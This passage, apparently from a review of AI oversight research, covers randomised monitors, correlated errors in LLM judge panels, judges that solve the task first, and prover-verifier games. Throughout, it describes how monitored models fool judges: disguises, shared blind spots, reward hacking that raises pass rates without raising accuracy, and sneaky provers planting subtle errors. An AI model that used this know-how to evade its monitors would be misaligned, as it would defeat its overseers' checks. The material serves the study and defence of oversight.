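| Cheap disguises | 0.3 | 0.6 | Fool it, gain 0.7 | Fool both, gain 0.4 |
| Shared blind spot | 0.7 | 0.7 | Fool it, gain 0.3 | Fool both, gain 0.3 |
| Cheap disguises that conflict | 0.3 | Impossible | Fool it, gain 0.7 | Fool one, gain 0.2 |

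Choosing between two monitors at random makes gaming less rewarding when disguises reduce the model's reward only slightly, but every bad output still passes. It has no effect when the monitors share a blind spot, and it halves the number of misses when the model can't use both disguises at once. When the model can use both and their reductions in reward add up, choosing each monitor with equal probability stops gaming only if each disguise reduces the reward by at least half the value of a pass.

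If one monitor is easier to fool, the developer should draw it less often. Suppose the model gains 1 point if it fools the monitor that is drawn, but whichever monitor is drawn, it loses 0.4 points by disguising its behavior from A and 0.9 by disguising it from B. If each monitor is drawn half the time, the model gains an average of 0.1 points by trying to fool A. If the developer draws A only 35% of the time, the model loses points on average whether it tries to fool A, B or both.

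### When a lottery beats every fixed rule

Geary and Gouk analyse such lotteries in general. The owner publishes the possible rules and their probabilities, then draws a rule at random for each decision. The best lottery does at least as well as the best fixed rule, because a fixed rule is a lottery with one possible outcome.

Their main theorem gives the condition for a fair draw to do strictly better. Let R(f) and R(g) be the error rates of two rules when the owner publishes each alone and agents respond to it. Let R(Q) be the error rate of a fair draw between them, and R* the lowest error rate of any fixed rule. The draw beats every fixed rule exactly when

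R(f) + R(g) − 2R(Q) > [R(f) − R*] + [R(g) − R*].

The left side is the benefit of mixing the two rules, and the right side is how far they fall short of the best fixed rule. The inequality just rearranges R(Q) < R*, so by itself it does not show when mixing helps. Geary and Gouk explain when it does by tracing the benefit to three mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Agents affected | What they do under the draw | Chance of passing |
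|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Can fool either rule, but fooling both isn't worth the cost | Fool one rule | Falls from 1 to 1/2 |
| Deterrence | Can fool either rule, but only at more than half the value of a pass | Nothing | Falls from 1 to 0 |
| Settling | Satisfy one rule already, and find the other too costly to fool for an extra half chance | Nothing | Falls from 1 to 1/2 |

The original two-monitor example illustrates deterrence, and conflicting disguises lead to dilution. If a good agent also has to adapt, all three mechanisms reduce its chance of passing by as much as a bad agent's. A lottery therefore helps only if the agents it discourages are mostly bad. Geary and Gouk recommend combining rules that are accurate on unaltered cases and that agents would have to game in different ways.

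In their simplest example, a cluster of bad points lies between two clusters of good ones, and each rule accepts everything on one side of a cut-off. Under the best fixed rule, all the bad points cross the cut-off and pass, while many good points on the far side fail, giving an error rate of 0.61. If the rule is instead chosen with equal probability from two, one accepting the left side and the other the right, a bad point can pass only one of them, and the error rate falls to 0.5. This illustrates dilution, but half the points are good, so tossing a coin for each point would do just as well. The result is more useful in a second example, where a ring of bad points surrounds the good ones and deterrence helps reduce the error rate from 0.43 to 0.34.

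Geary and Gouk also simulated gaming on real data about card fraud, credit risk and house prices. Picking one of two decision trees at random, with equal odds, was more accurate than using the best single tree by 13, 8 and 15 percentage points respectively, at the level of gaming difficulty that most favoured the random choice on each dataset. When gaming was very hard, nobody gamed either system, and when it was very easy, everyone could game both. Choosing among more than two trees added little.

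### Keeping to the lottery

A developer can also randomise the verdicts of a single monitor. In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, Braverman and Garg (2020) studied rules that pass each score with a certain probability. They looked for the rule that maximises accuracy minus the effort qualified agents spend on gaming. For a broad class of assumptions about the effort needed to change a score, the best such rule gives no agent a reason to change theirs.

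In the threshold example, suppose the model loses as much by inflating a score by 0.2 as it gains from a pass, and proportionally less for smaller increases. The developer rejects scores below 0.5, accepts scores above 0.7, and between them raises the chance of passing steadily from 0 to 1. The model then loses at least as much as it gains by inflating a score, so it has no reason to do it. The monitor wrongly passes 2.5% of outputs and wrongly rejects another 2.5%. A fixed threshold of 0.8 would do better if the model inflated the scores of all its outputs, but much worse if it inflated only those of bad ones, because the threshold would then wrongly reject 20% of outputs.

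However, the developer will be tempted to abandon the lottery, because once the model stops inflating scores, a fixed threshold of 0.6 would remove the remaining errors. If the developer switches, the model again benefits from inflating scores, and the misses return. Braverman and Garg prove that every lottery that is more accurate than any fixed rule creates this temptation. They suggest making the evidence noisier, for example by restricting what the judge can see, because that commitment is easier to keep than a lottery. Geary and Gouk point out that a lottery is credible only if the owner draws as announced, which may require audits or publicly verifiable randomness.

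The timing of the owner's draw also matters. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) studies an owner who must learn a good rule while an adversary chooses the agents. If the owner draws a rule after the agents respond, it can still make many times as many mistakes as the best fixed rule, and this multiple grows with the number of ways an agent can change its features. If the owner reveals the drawn rule before the agents respond, its extra mistakes per round shrink towards zero over time.

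Geary and Gouk reach a seemingly conflicting result because they assume the owner already knows what the agents are like and how they will respond. An owner who is still learning gets more information from agents who know the rule they face. A late draw is therefore better suited to a developer who already has two good monitors than to one who is still finding out what works.

### When agents pool what they see

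Geary and Gouk tested how long a rule stays secret when agents share their experiences. Simulated agents faced the rule one after another and reported its verdicts, with 5% of the reports wrong. They knew the owner was using one of six decision trees or a mixture of them, and updated their beliefs with each report.

On the card-fraud data, a hidden tree at first did at least as well as a published lottery. Within 100 reports, the hidden tree's accuracy had fallen below the lottery's, to what it would have been if the owner had published the tree. The lottery remained more accurate because agents who know the odds still cannot predict the next draw. On the other two datasets, the hidden tree had a larger initial advantage, and some trees were so alike that the agents never became certain which one they faced. They still learned enough to bring the hidden tree's accuracy below the lottery's.

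The figure of 100 reports depends on having only six possible trees. A monitor that could be any of millions of rules would take longer to identify, although an agent may need to learn only one of the monitor's blind spots.

Geary and Gouk ran a similar test with the cautious agents that Hikri and Rosenfeld describe. These agents avoid cases on which the possible rules disagree, so they learn little from watching verdicts. On two of the three datasets, they never identified the hidden tree. But when agents had a 5% chance of deliberately testing a case on which the trees disagreed, the hidden tree lost its advantage on all three datasets. Some agents that METR investigated took similar risks to learn about their scorer.

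### Hidden and random judges in training

None of these studies trained a language model, so applying them to training is an inference. Secrecy probably offers little protection during training, because a single model receives all the verdicts and the observations are therefore already pooled. If a developer scores 256 answers per step, the model gets more than 100 verdicts in the first step and many thousands over a full run. Training uses this information much less efficiently than Geary and Gouk's simulated agents did, but it doesn't need to identify the whole rule. Wang's models learned about their judges only through rewards and still exploited them.

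Choosing the monitor at random would not lose its effect in this way, but it may not deter a model in training. If the developer picks one of two judges at random for each answer, the model's expected reward is the average of their scores. A trick that always fools one judge and never the other therefore earns half the full reward on average. Whether training reinforces the trick depends on how much other answers earn.

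The more easily fooled judges in Lyu and colleagues' experiments initially passed more than half of the answers to easy problems but far fewer than half of the answers to hard ones. With similar pass rates, a trick that passes half the time would earn less reward than the average answer on easy problems, so choosing the monitor at random would stop the trick from spreading there. On hard problems the trick would earn more than the average answer, and random choice would only slow its spread.

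Deterrence also requires gaming to remain difficult, but a model that has learned a trick can usually repeat it easily. If some kind of answer fools both judges, it earns the full reward, and training can reinforce it as if there were only one judge. Choosing the judge at random is therefore most useful in training when the judges make different errors and the model cannot easily exploit both judges' errors in the same answer.

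Secrecy is more useful after release, provided the developer has not trained the model against the same monitor. A deployed model may see too few verdicts to work out what the monitor misses, especially if its copies cannot exchange messages and the developer does not explain why an output was blocked. The developer can also hide which monitors a lottery might pick. In Geary and Gouk's simulations, this sometimes gave extra protection at first, but the benefit faded as agents pooled their observations. It is safer to use a lottery that would still deter gaming if the model knew every monitor in it.

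## Panels of judges and judges that solve the task first

A developer can show every output to several judges and combine their verdicts instead of drawing one judge at random. How much this helps depends on how often the judges make the same mistake.

### The arithmetic of a panel

Suppose three judges each miss 20% of bad outputs, and a strict panel passes an output only if all three pass it. The panel misses 0.8% of bad outputs (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) if the judges' errors are independent, but 20%, the same as a single judge, if they all miss the same outputs. A majority vote can do worse than a single judge, because a bad output passes if any two of the three miss it.

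| Votes needed to pass | Fewest possible misses | Misses if errors are independent | Most possible misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0% | 0.8% | 20% |
| Two of three | 0% | 10.4% | 30% |

A strict panel also raises more false alarms. If each judge rejects 10% of good outputs, the panel rejects 27% of them when the judges' errors are independent, and between 10% and 30% however the errors are correlated.

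In general, a strict panel never misses more than its best member does. If its n members have miss rates p₁ to pₙ, it misses at least

p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1),

or nothing if that is negative. Two judges that each miss 70% must therefore share at least 40%, however different they are. Between these limits, the overlap of two judges depends on the correlation ρ between their errors:

shared misses = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

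For two judges that each miss 20%, this is 4% plus 16% times ρ, so a correlation of 0.375 gives 10%.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that correlations between pairs of judges no longer determine a panel's result once it has three or more judges. If three judges each miss 20% of bad outputs and every pair has 10% in common, all three could miss the same 10%, or there could be no output that all three miss. A developer who wants a strict panel's miss rate has to directly count the bad outputs that every judge misses.

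### How far language models' mistakes overlap

When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong option. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, pairs of models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company. They also overlapped more between more accurate models, even when those models came from different companies and had different designs.

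Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that the models pick the same option, given the probabilities each assigns to the options. Expected agreement is the chance that two independent models with the same accuracies would do so. On questions with four options, two independent models with 80% accuracy agree 65.3% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3). If two models with that accuracy actually agree 80% of the time, the measure is 0.42. It is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical, fully confident ones.

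Goel and colleagues found that the measure rose with capability across 130 models. They also showed that accuracy does not fully explain judges' preference for similar models. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and a larger Llama model's 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

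Later models also fail on the same questions. Chen gave 330 competition maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted 2.3%. Multiple-choice tests can hide such joint failures, because in a large group some model will probably guess right. On 79 science questions, at least one model answered each question correctly when given options, but all the models failed on 10 questions when they had to write their own answers.

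Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this overlap does to a panel. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, the panel carries as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

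The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Some of the apparent errors may come from sentences that people also read differently. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

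Disagreement within a panel does not reveal errors that all the judges share. If every judge overrates confident answers by 0.2, their scores look exactly as they would if confident answers really were better by 0.2. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove the general result that judges' scores alone cannot distinguish a shared error from a real difference in quality. They also show that selection magnifies whatever error remains after averaging. If a developer keeps the best-scoring of K outputs and the panel's errors are normally distributed around zero, the winner's score can overstate its quality on average by up to √(2 ln K) standard deviations of the panel's error. This limit is about 2.4 standard deviations for the best of 16 outputs and 3.3 for the best of 256.

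### Different families and internal probes

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested whether developers can reduce shared errors by choosing judges from different model families, or by reading a judge's internal activity instead of its written verdict. The tests used 15 open models from five families, with between 1.7 and 405 billion parameters. Pairs of models judged the same true and false claims, and the researchers counted how often both accepted a false one.

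The internal readings came from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true claims from false ones by a model's internal activity. Both probes in a pair accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for pairs of written verdicts set to accept equally many claims overall. In the two-judge formula, the part due to individual error rates fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. Probes shared fewer errors because each made fewer errors, and their remaining errors were at least as correlated as those of the written verdicts. The comparison favours the probes, which had learned from labelled examples.

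Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but shared misses fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, shared misses were slightly more common across families than within them. The rate of shared misses ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so testing a pair is a far better way to estimate its rate than knowing who made the models.

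*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer benefit from mixing model families. It found that a model often checks another family's solutions better than its own, because models favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. The two results are compatible because Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims that neither model had written, so this favouritism could not arise. A judge from a different family than the monitored model is a sensible choice, but judges on a panel drawn from several families still share many errors.

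Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They gave both judges a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both judges accept both claims, they must share an error. For written verdicts, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the method detected 30% to 78% of the shared misses, depending on the dataset. It cannot detect an error when both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as those of two judges who are right.

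### A trained model that fooled judges it had never met

The overlaps measured so far come from outputs that nobody had optimised against a judge. Zhou examined what happens to a panel after training. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school maths problems and judged them without an answer key. Training then made the answers the model had accepted more likely and those it had rejected less likely. Zhou ran this cycle twice, with new problems the second time, and turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its accuracy low. For the ground-truth check, Zhou compared final answers with a key that neither the judge nor the training used.

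In the experiment described earlier, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test problems rose to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the pass rate tracked accuracy, so rewarding the judge's verdicts had caused the inflation. The wrong answers that passed after training contained arithmetic errors but were tidy and shorter than before, so they did not rely on odd formatting or extra length.

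Zhou then showed the model's answers to judges that had played no part in its training.

| Judge | Wrong answers passed before training | Wrong answers passed after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Strict panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the panel's best run. Across three runs, the panel passed an average of 65% of wrong answers after training.

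Before training, correlated errors accounted for much of the strict panel's 44% miss rate, since independent errors would have given 24%. After training, the panel missed 55%, barely better than the 57% its strictest member missed alone. The main problem by then was that training against one judge had raised the miss rates of all three. With rates that high, the panel had to miss at least 39%, and independent errors would have given 47%.

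When the panel's verdict was used as the reward, the model learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and the panel's miss rate rose from 41% to 73%. A Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel went from missing 56% of wrong answers to missing 85%, while accuracy did not change.

A judge's pass rate can exceed the model's accuracy by at most the share of answers the model gets wrong, and it reaches that limit if the judge passes everything. At 20% accuracy the limit is 80 percentage points, and Zhou observed a gap of 74. With step-by-step reasoning turned on, Qwen3-4B was right about 84% of the time and the gap was 9 points. Even at low accuracy, the inflation does not always occur. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma as both model and judge, it appeared in three of five runs.

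### Why no vote escapes a shared sense of plausibility

Zhou's explanation is that judges without an answer key all respond to how plausible an answer looks. Let s be the plausibility of a wrong answer, and let qᵢ(s) be the probability that judge i passes it, which never falls as s rises. A way of combining verdicts is monotone if an extra vote to pass never turns a pass into a fail. Unanimity, majority voting and weighted voting are all monotone.

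If s rises, every judge becomes at least as likely to pass the answer. In a monotone panel, extra votes to pass can only help the answer, so the panel also becomes at least as likely to pass it. If every judge is almost certain to pass an answer, so is any monotone panel that accepts unanimous approval. A model that makes its wrong answers more plausible therefore gets more of them past every such panel.

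Suppose half of a model's wrong answers look clumsy, and each of three judges passes them 10% of the time. The other half look convincing, and each judge passes them 90% of the time. Each judge then misses 50% of wrong answers overall. If the judges' errors were independent, a panel that accepts an answer only when all three pass it would miss 12.5%. The actual rate is the average of 0.1³ and 0.9³, or 36.5%. If training makes all the wrong answers convincing, this panel misses 73% and a majority vote misses 97%.

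The same reasoning applies when judges share doubts about good answers, which is why Yue and Vance's five-judge jury did not prevent the model from learning to withhold correct answers. A rule that treated unanimous approval as suspicious would not be monotone, but it would reject many of the best answers.

The argument assumes that every judge relies on the same cue. A judge that runs a program or checks a sum with a calculator uses evidence other than plausibility. A strict panel that includes such a judge can reject a convincing wrong answer even if every other member passes it. A new member can lower the panel's miss rate after training only if it uses a different kind of evidence, and choosing a different brand of model does not guarantee that.

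### A judge that commits to its own answer

A judge can get different evidence by attempting the task itself. Zhou's Qwen3-4B judge solved 93% of the test problems when it could reason and did not see the model's answer. But when Zhou showed it an answer and told it to recompute the solution before scoring, it passed 71.9% of the wrong answers. Seeing the answer first seems to have biased the judge's own working towards it.

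Zhou then required the judge to write its own answer first and pass the model's answer only if the two matched. The miss rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the model's answer throughout. Hiding the model's answer until the judge had finished gave almost the same result on the full test set, where the judge missed about 1% of wrong answers and accepted 97% of correct ones. A Llama judge that had hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones missed 3.5% of wrong answers once it had to answer first.

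A short argument shows why this works. Let c be the correct answer, a the model's wrong answer and S the answer to which the judge commits. The judge passes a only if S = a. Since a is wrong, S = a means that S is wrong too. The probability of a miss therefore cannot exceed the probability that the judge is wrong:

miss rate ≤ 1 − (judge's accuracy on the task).

The relevant figure is the judge's accuracy on the problems the model gets wrong, which may be harder than average. For Zhou's judge, the bound was about 7%.

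The actual miss rate is usually lower, because two wrong answers need not match. On Kim and colleagues' first leaderboard, pairs of models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. At that rate, a judge that is wrong on 20% of these problems would miss the model's error on 12% of them. Shared errors still matter, but only on problems the judge gets wrong.

The bound can also be used to test whether a judge works independently. A developer can measure how often the judge fails when it solves the problems without seeing a candidate answer. If a judge that supposedly solves first and then compares passes wrong answers more often than that, the candidate answer must be influencing it. The judge that Zhou told to recompute passed wrong answers at roughly ten times its 7% limit.

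Zhou also used a judge of this kind to supply the training reward. The judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. Across three runs, the judge passed none of about 380 wrong answers, before or after training. The new reward prevented the inflation but didn't teach the model to solve more problems, since the model's accuracy hardly changed.

This safeguard seems rare in practice. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, examined 24 judge templates from eight widely used evaluation packages. None required the judge to commit to its own answer before seeing the candidate answer, and nine had it work through the problem with the candidate answer in view, which is the version that failed in Zhou's test.

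### When the judge cannot solve the task

If a judge is usually wrong, the bound allows it to miss almost everything. Zhou had judges choose among 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and measured the gap between how often they approved their choices and how often those programs worked. Committing to its own solution first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 percentage points for a judge with 8 billion parameters. Doing so increased the gap from 59 to 64 points for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

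Gozel found the same limit with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs for each task in batches of eight, using the two best-scoring programs as the starting point for each new batch. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed a separate set of hidden tests.

| Task | Ordinary judge, two runs | Judge that commits first, two runs |
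|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the first task, the ordinary judge described the faulty line accurately but gave it as a reason for a perfect score. Having the judge write its own program first removed the problem, because that program was correct. On the second task, the judge's own program accepted badly formed durations. In one run, the search settled on programs that passed exactly the same share of hidden tests as the judge's program, while the evaluation score was 0.99. The programs probably shared the judge's mistake, and the scores did not reveal this.

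Gozel recommends having the judge solve a few tasks first and checking its answers against tests it has not seen. For Opus, this cost about 15 pence. Opus failed the duration task in all three attempts, which correctly predicted that it would have trouble judging it. But it also solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, so the perfect results on that task may be partly due to luck. A judge that solves a task only sometimes could commit to several independent solutions, but this helps only if its failures vary. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved the interval task every time and was hardly fooled even as an ordinary judge, so a model's general capability does not reliably predict whether it can judge a particular task.

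These results come from four small tasks, two of which showed no gap under either kind of judge. They still point to a serious difficulty for oversight, because a monitor is often smaller and cheaper to run than the model it checks. A judge that commits to its own answer first rejects every correct answer to a problem it gets wrong. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, it overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. If such a judge supplied the training reward, it would penalise a model for being right where the judge is wrong and reward it for reproducing the judge's mistakes. If those mistakes follow a pattern, the model may repeat them on new questions.

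The method also needs answers that a program or judge can reliably compare. Numbers are easy to compare, but two good essays may have little in common, and a correct program can differ from the judge's in every line. Many monitoring questions, such as whether an agent concealed something in its report, have no answer that the judge could work out from the task alone. For open-ended work, Zhou suggests that the judge could instead commit to a scoring guide or a set of tests before reading the output, but leaves this for future research.

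## Training a verifier against a model that tries to mislead it

A judge that solves the task before grading an answer fails when the task is too hard for it. But checking a solution can be much easier than finding one, if the solution sets out steps that a weaker model can follow. In a prover-verifier game, a developer trains a weak model, the verifier, to judge solutions, and a stronger model, the prover, to convince the verifier, sometimes of wrong answers. The verifier corresponds to the monitor, and the prover to the monitored model.

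### Completeness and soundness

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, took two standards for a verifier from the theory of interactive proofs. The prover sends the verifier a message, and the verifier then answers a yes-or-no question.

- A verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it to answer yes when yes is correct.
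- A verifier is sound if no prover can ever get it to answer yes when no is correct.

A sound verifier has no misses, whatever the model does, but a complete verifier avoids false alarms only if the model supplies the right proof.

Suppose a verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign but can examine only a few small patches. If the image does contain one, a prover can prove that it does by sending the sign's location. If it doesn't, the verifier won't find a sign at any location the prover sends.

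Training rewards the verifier for correct answers and the prover whenever the verifier answers yes. Their rewards therefore conflict only when the correct answer is no.

### Why the verifier should commit first

The outcome depends on which player chooses its strategy first. Anil and colleagues compared eight orders in which the prover and verifier choose their strategies and chance picks the question. In all eight, the prover still sends its message before the verifier answers. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player would gain by changing its own, given the order of moves.

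| Order | Is every equilibrium sound and complete? | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier first, with the question and the prover's choice after it | Yes | It does not |
| Both at once, then the question | No | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover, then verifier, then the question | No | The prover sends nothing informative |
| Question before the verifier's choice | No | The verifier picks a fixed answer and learns no way of checking |

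A small problem from their paper shows why. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the verifier must decide whether it is 1 from the prover's message alone. The prover can either report the bit truthfully or always send a blank. It cannot send a 1 when the bit is 0, so a message of 1 proves that the bit is 1.

The verifier's penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct answer, and the prover's penalty is −log₂ of the probability the verifier gives to "yes". Anil and colleagues let the verifier be certain, which makes some penalties infinite, so the table caps its confidence at 99%.

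| Verifier's rule | Prover reports the bit | Prover always sends a blank |
|---|---|---|
| 99% yes after a 1, otherwise 1% yes | Prover 3.3, verifier 0.01 | Prover 6.6, verifier 3.3 |
| 50% yes after any message | Prover 1, verifier 1 | Prover 1, verifier 1 |

If the prover commits first, it sends blanks, because they leave the verifier guessing and result in a penalty of 1. Reporting the bit would lead the verifier to adopt the strict rule, which would result in a penalty of 3.3. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of spreading so much noise that nobody can tell what is true.

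If the verifier commits first, it adopts the strict rule. The prover then does best by reporting the bit, and the verifier is almost always right. If both choose at once, this outcome is stable, but so is the one where the verifier guesses in response to blanks. In both cases, neither player gains by changing its strategy alone.

The general proof for a verifier that commits first assumes that some available rule is sound and complete. Any other rule has a fault, either a bad case that some message can get accepted or a good case that no message can. Once the prover makes its best response, that fault causes the verifier some loss. The sound and complete rule causes none, so the verifier does better by switching to it.

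Committing first does not by itself keep a verifier from being fooled. The frozen judges in Wang's experiments were also fixed first, but the models learned to fool them because nobody had chosen those judges with the models' responses in mind.

Anil and colleagues tested the idea on images of 10 by 10 pixels, each with one red or blue plus sign. The small networks they trained learned the protocol described above, with the prover sending locations and the verifier checking them. They then froze the verifier and attacked it, both by training the prover further and by optimising its messages directly. The verifier accepted almost no false claims under the first attack and about 1% under the second. A verifier trained only with a cooperative prover accepted every false claim. These figures come from the best of four training runs, at the point where the verifier did best.

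### The first version with language models

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to grade-school maths in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using models from the GPT-4 family. Their main verifier's initial training used a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

In each round, the researchers first trained a verifier to score solutions from the starting model and the provers of earlier rounds, using equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. They then trained one prover to play two roles, which its prompt assigned at random. The prover earned reward for solutions that the verifier scored highly, but they had to be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. Both models started afresh in each round, so only the verifier's training data carried over.

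The sneaky solutions became subtler. One from an early round discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" at length. A later one, about how much paint two flatmates needed, was sound except that it divided 1,150 by 400 to get 3.25 instead of 2.875, which led to an answer of four cans instead of three.

To measure robustness, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers against the verifiers from five rounds, using three reward schemes. The attackers generally needed more training to beat verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack on a version from after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. The main verifier, a tenth of that size, remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4.

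Training became unstable and the solutions degenerated when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a similar model. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out badly tuned settings as the cause of either result.

### Human checkers and the cost in accuracy

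The researchers also asked 75 contractors to judge solutions within 45 seconds each, without a calculator or scratch paper. When training rewarded only correct answers, the prover's solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable, and the contractors judged them less accurately and more slowly. Solutions from the helpful prover became easier to judge from round to round. By the end, the contractors judged them about as well as solutions from the starting model, although the prover now solved many more problems.

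Over the same rounds, people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes. The evidence is weak because it comes from a pilot in which ten people judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. If the effect is real, the method also produces a model that is better at misleading people.

Training for checkable answers reduced accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only to be correct.

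The conflict between accuracy and checkability also appears in newer models. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gave weaker models part of a stronger model's written reasoning and had them finish the task. Of the 12 reasoning models tested, the best performers wrote reasoning that helped the weaker models least.

### When the verifier learns style instead

If the helpful and sneaky provers write differently, style predicts correctness, and a verifier can score well in training by recognising who wrote a solution instead of checking it. In Kirchner and colleagues' first round, a very small classifier could tell the two provers apart almost perfectly. By the last round, it did little better than chance.

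This depended on how the prover was rewarded. The successful scheme gave it a flat penalty for any solution to which the verifier gave a below-average score, which pushed both roles towards whatever the verifier scored highly. Another scheme prioritized correctness or incorrectness, depending on the role. The two roles' styles then stayed distinct, and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool.

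*Prover-Verifier Games for AI Control*, a 2026 workshop paper, removes the shortcut more directly by showing the sneaky prover the helpful solution before it writes its own. The sneaky prover can then copy the style and change only the part that matters. At finding backdoors hidden in code, a 0.5-billion-parameter verifier trained this way did at least as well as a 7-billion-parameter model without this training. It also coped better with attackers stronger than those it trained against.

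### Separating solving from explaining

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the prover's work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator receives the correct answer so that it can avoid it, and writes convincing arguments for wrong answers.

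The solver and translators used Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier used Qwen2-1.5B. On 1,024 grade-school maths problems, the solver got 57.0% right. The full system got nearly the same score, 56.9%, because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. A prover trained in the ordinary game got 22.3%.

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. The ordinary prover lost 35 percentage points, compared with about 20 in the OpenAI experiment, and Kim and Lee suggest that having no room to reason before writing its proof may have hurt its performance. The translations became shorter and better structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found them easier to check.

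Accuracy is also the wrong measure of whether the verifier works. The solver got 43% of the problems wrong, and on those the translator had to argue for a wrong answer. In training, the translator lost reward if such an argument was convincing. After release, neither the translator nor the verifier has the answer key, and accuracy doesn't measure how many of these arguments would get past the verifier.

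A translated proof can show that an answer is correct, but not how the solver found it. That is enough for a monitor that checks answers, but one that looks for bad intentions would still need to read the model's original reasoning.

### Verifiers that ask questions

In the games so far, the prover sends one message. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) let the verifier query the prover over several rounds, which in theory allows the verifier to check a much larger class of problems.

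In one test, the verifier had to decide whether two small networks of points had the same pattern of connections. The verifier can pick a random point in one network and ask the prover for its match in the other. A prover that keeps finding good matches is probably telling the truth. Verifiers that could ask questions learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly, while those that received a single message did not improve.

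The gains were smaller on a realistic task. GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether a program met its specification, with GPT-4o as the prover. The faulty programs contained subtle bugs, typically a change of about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, the question-asking verifiers were about 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone. The single-message version also improved, but by less.

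### When no verifier is perfect

The theorem assumes that a perfect rule is available to the verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day show that its conclusion can fail when even the best available rule makes some errors.

Suppose 99% of a model's outputs are good. A careful rule rejects 2% of the good ones and passes 10% of the bad ones, for an overall error rate of about 2.1%. A rule that passes everything has an error rate of 1%. A verifier that minimises its average error will therefore commit to passing everything, even though the careful rule catches 90% of the bad outputs.

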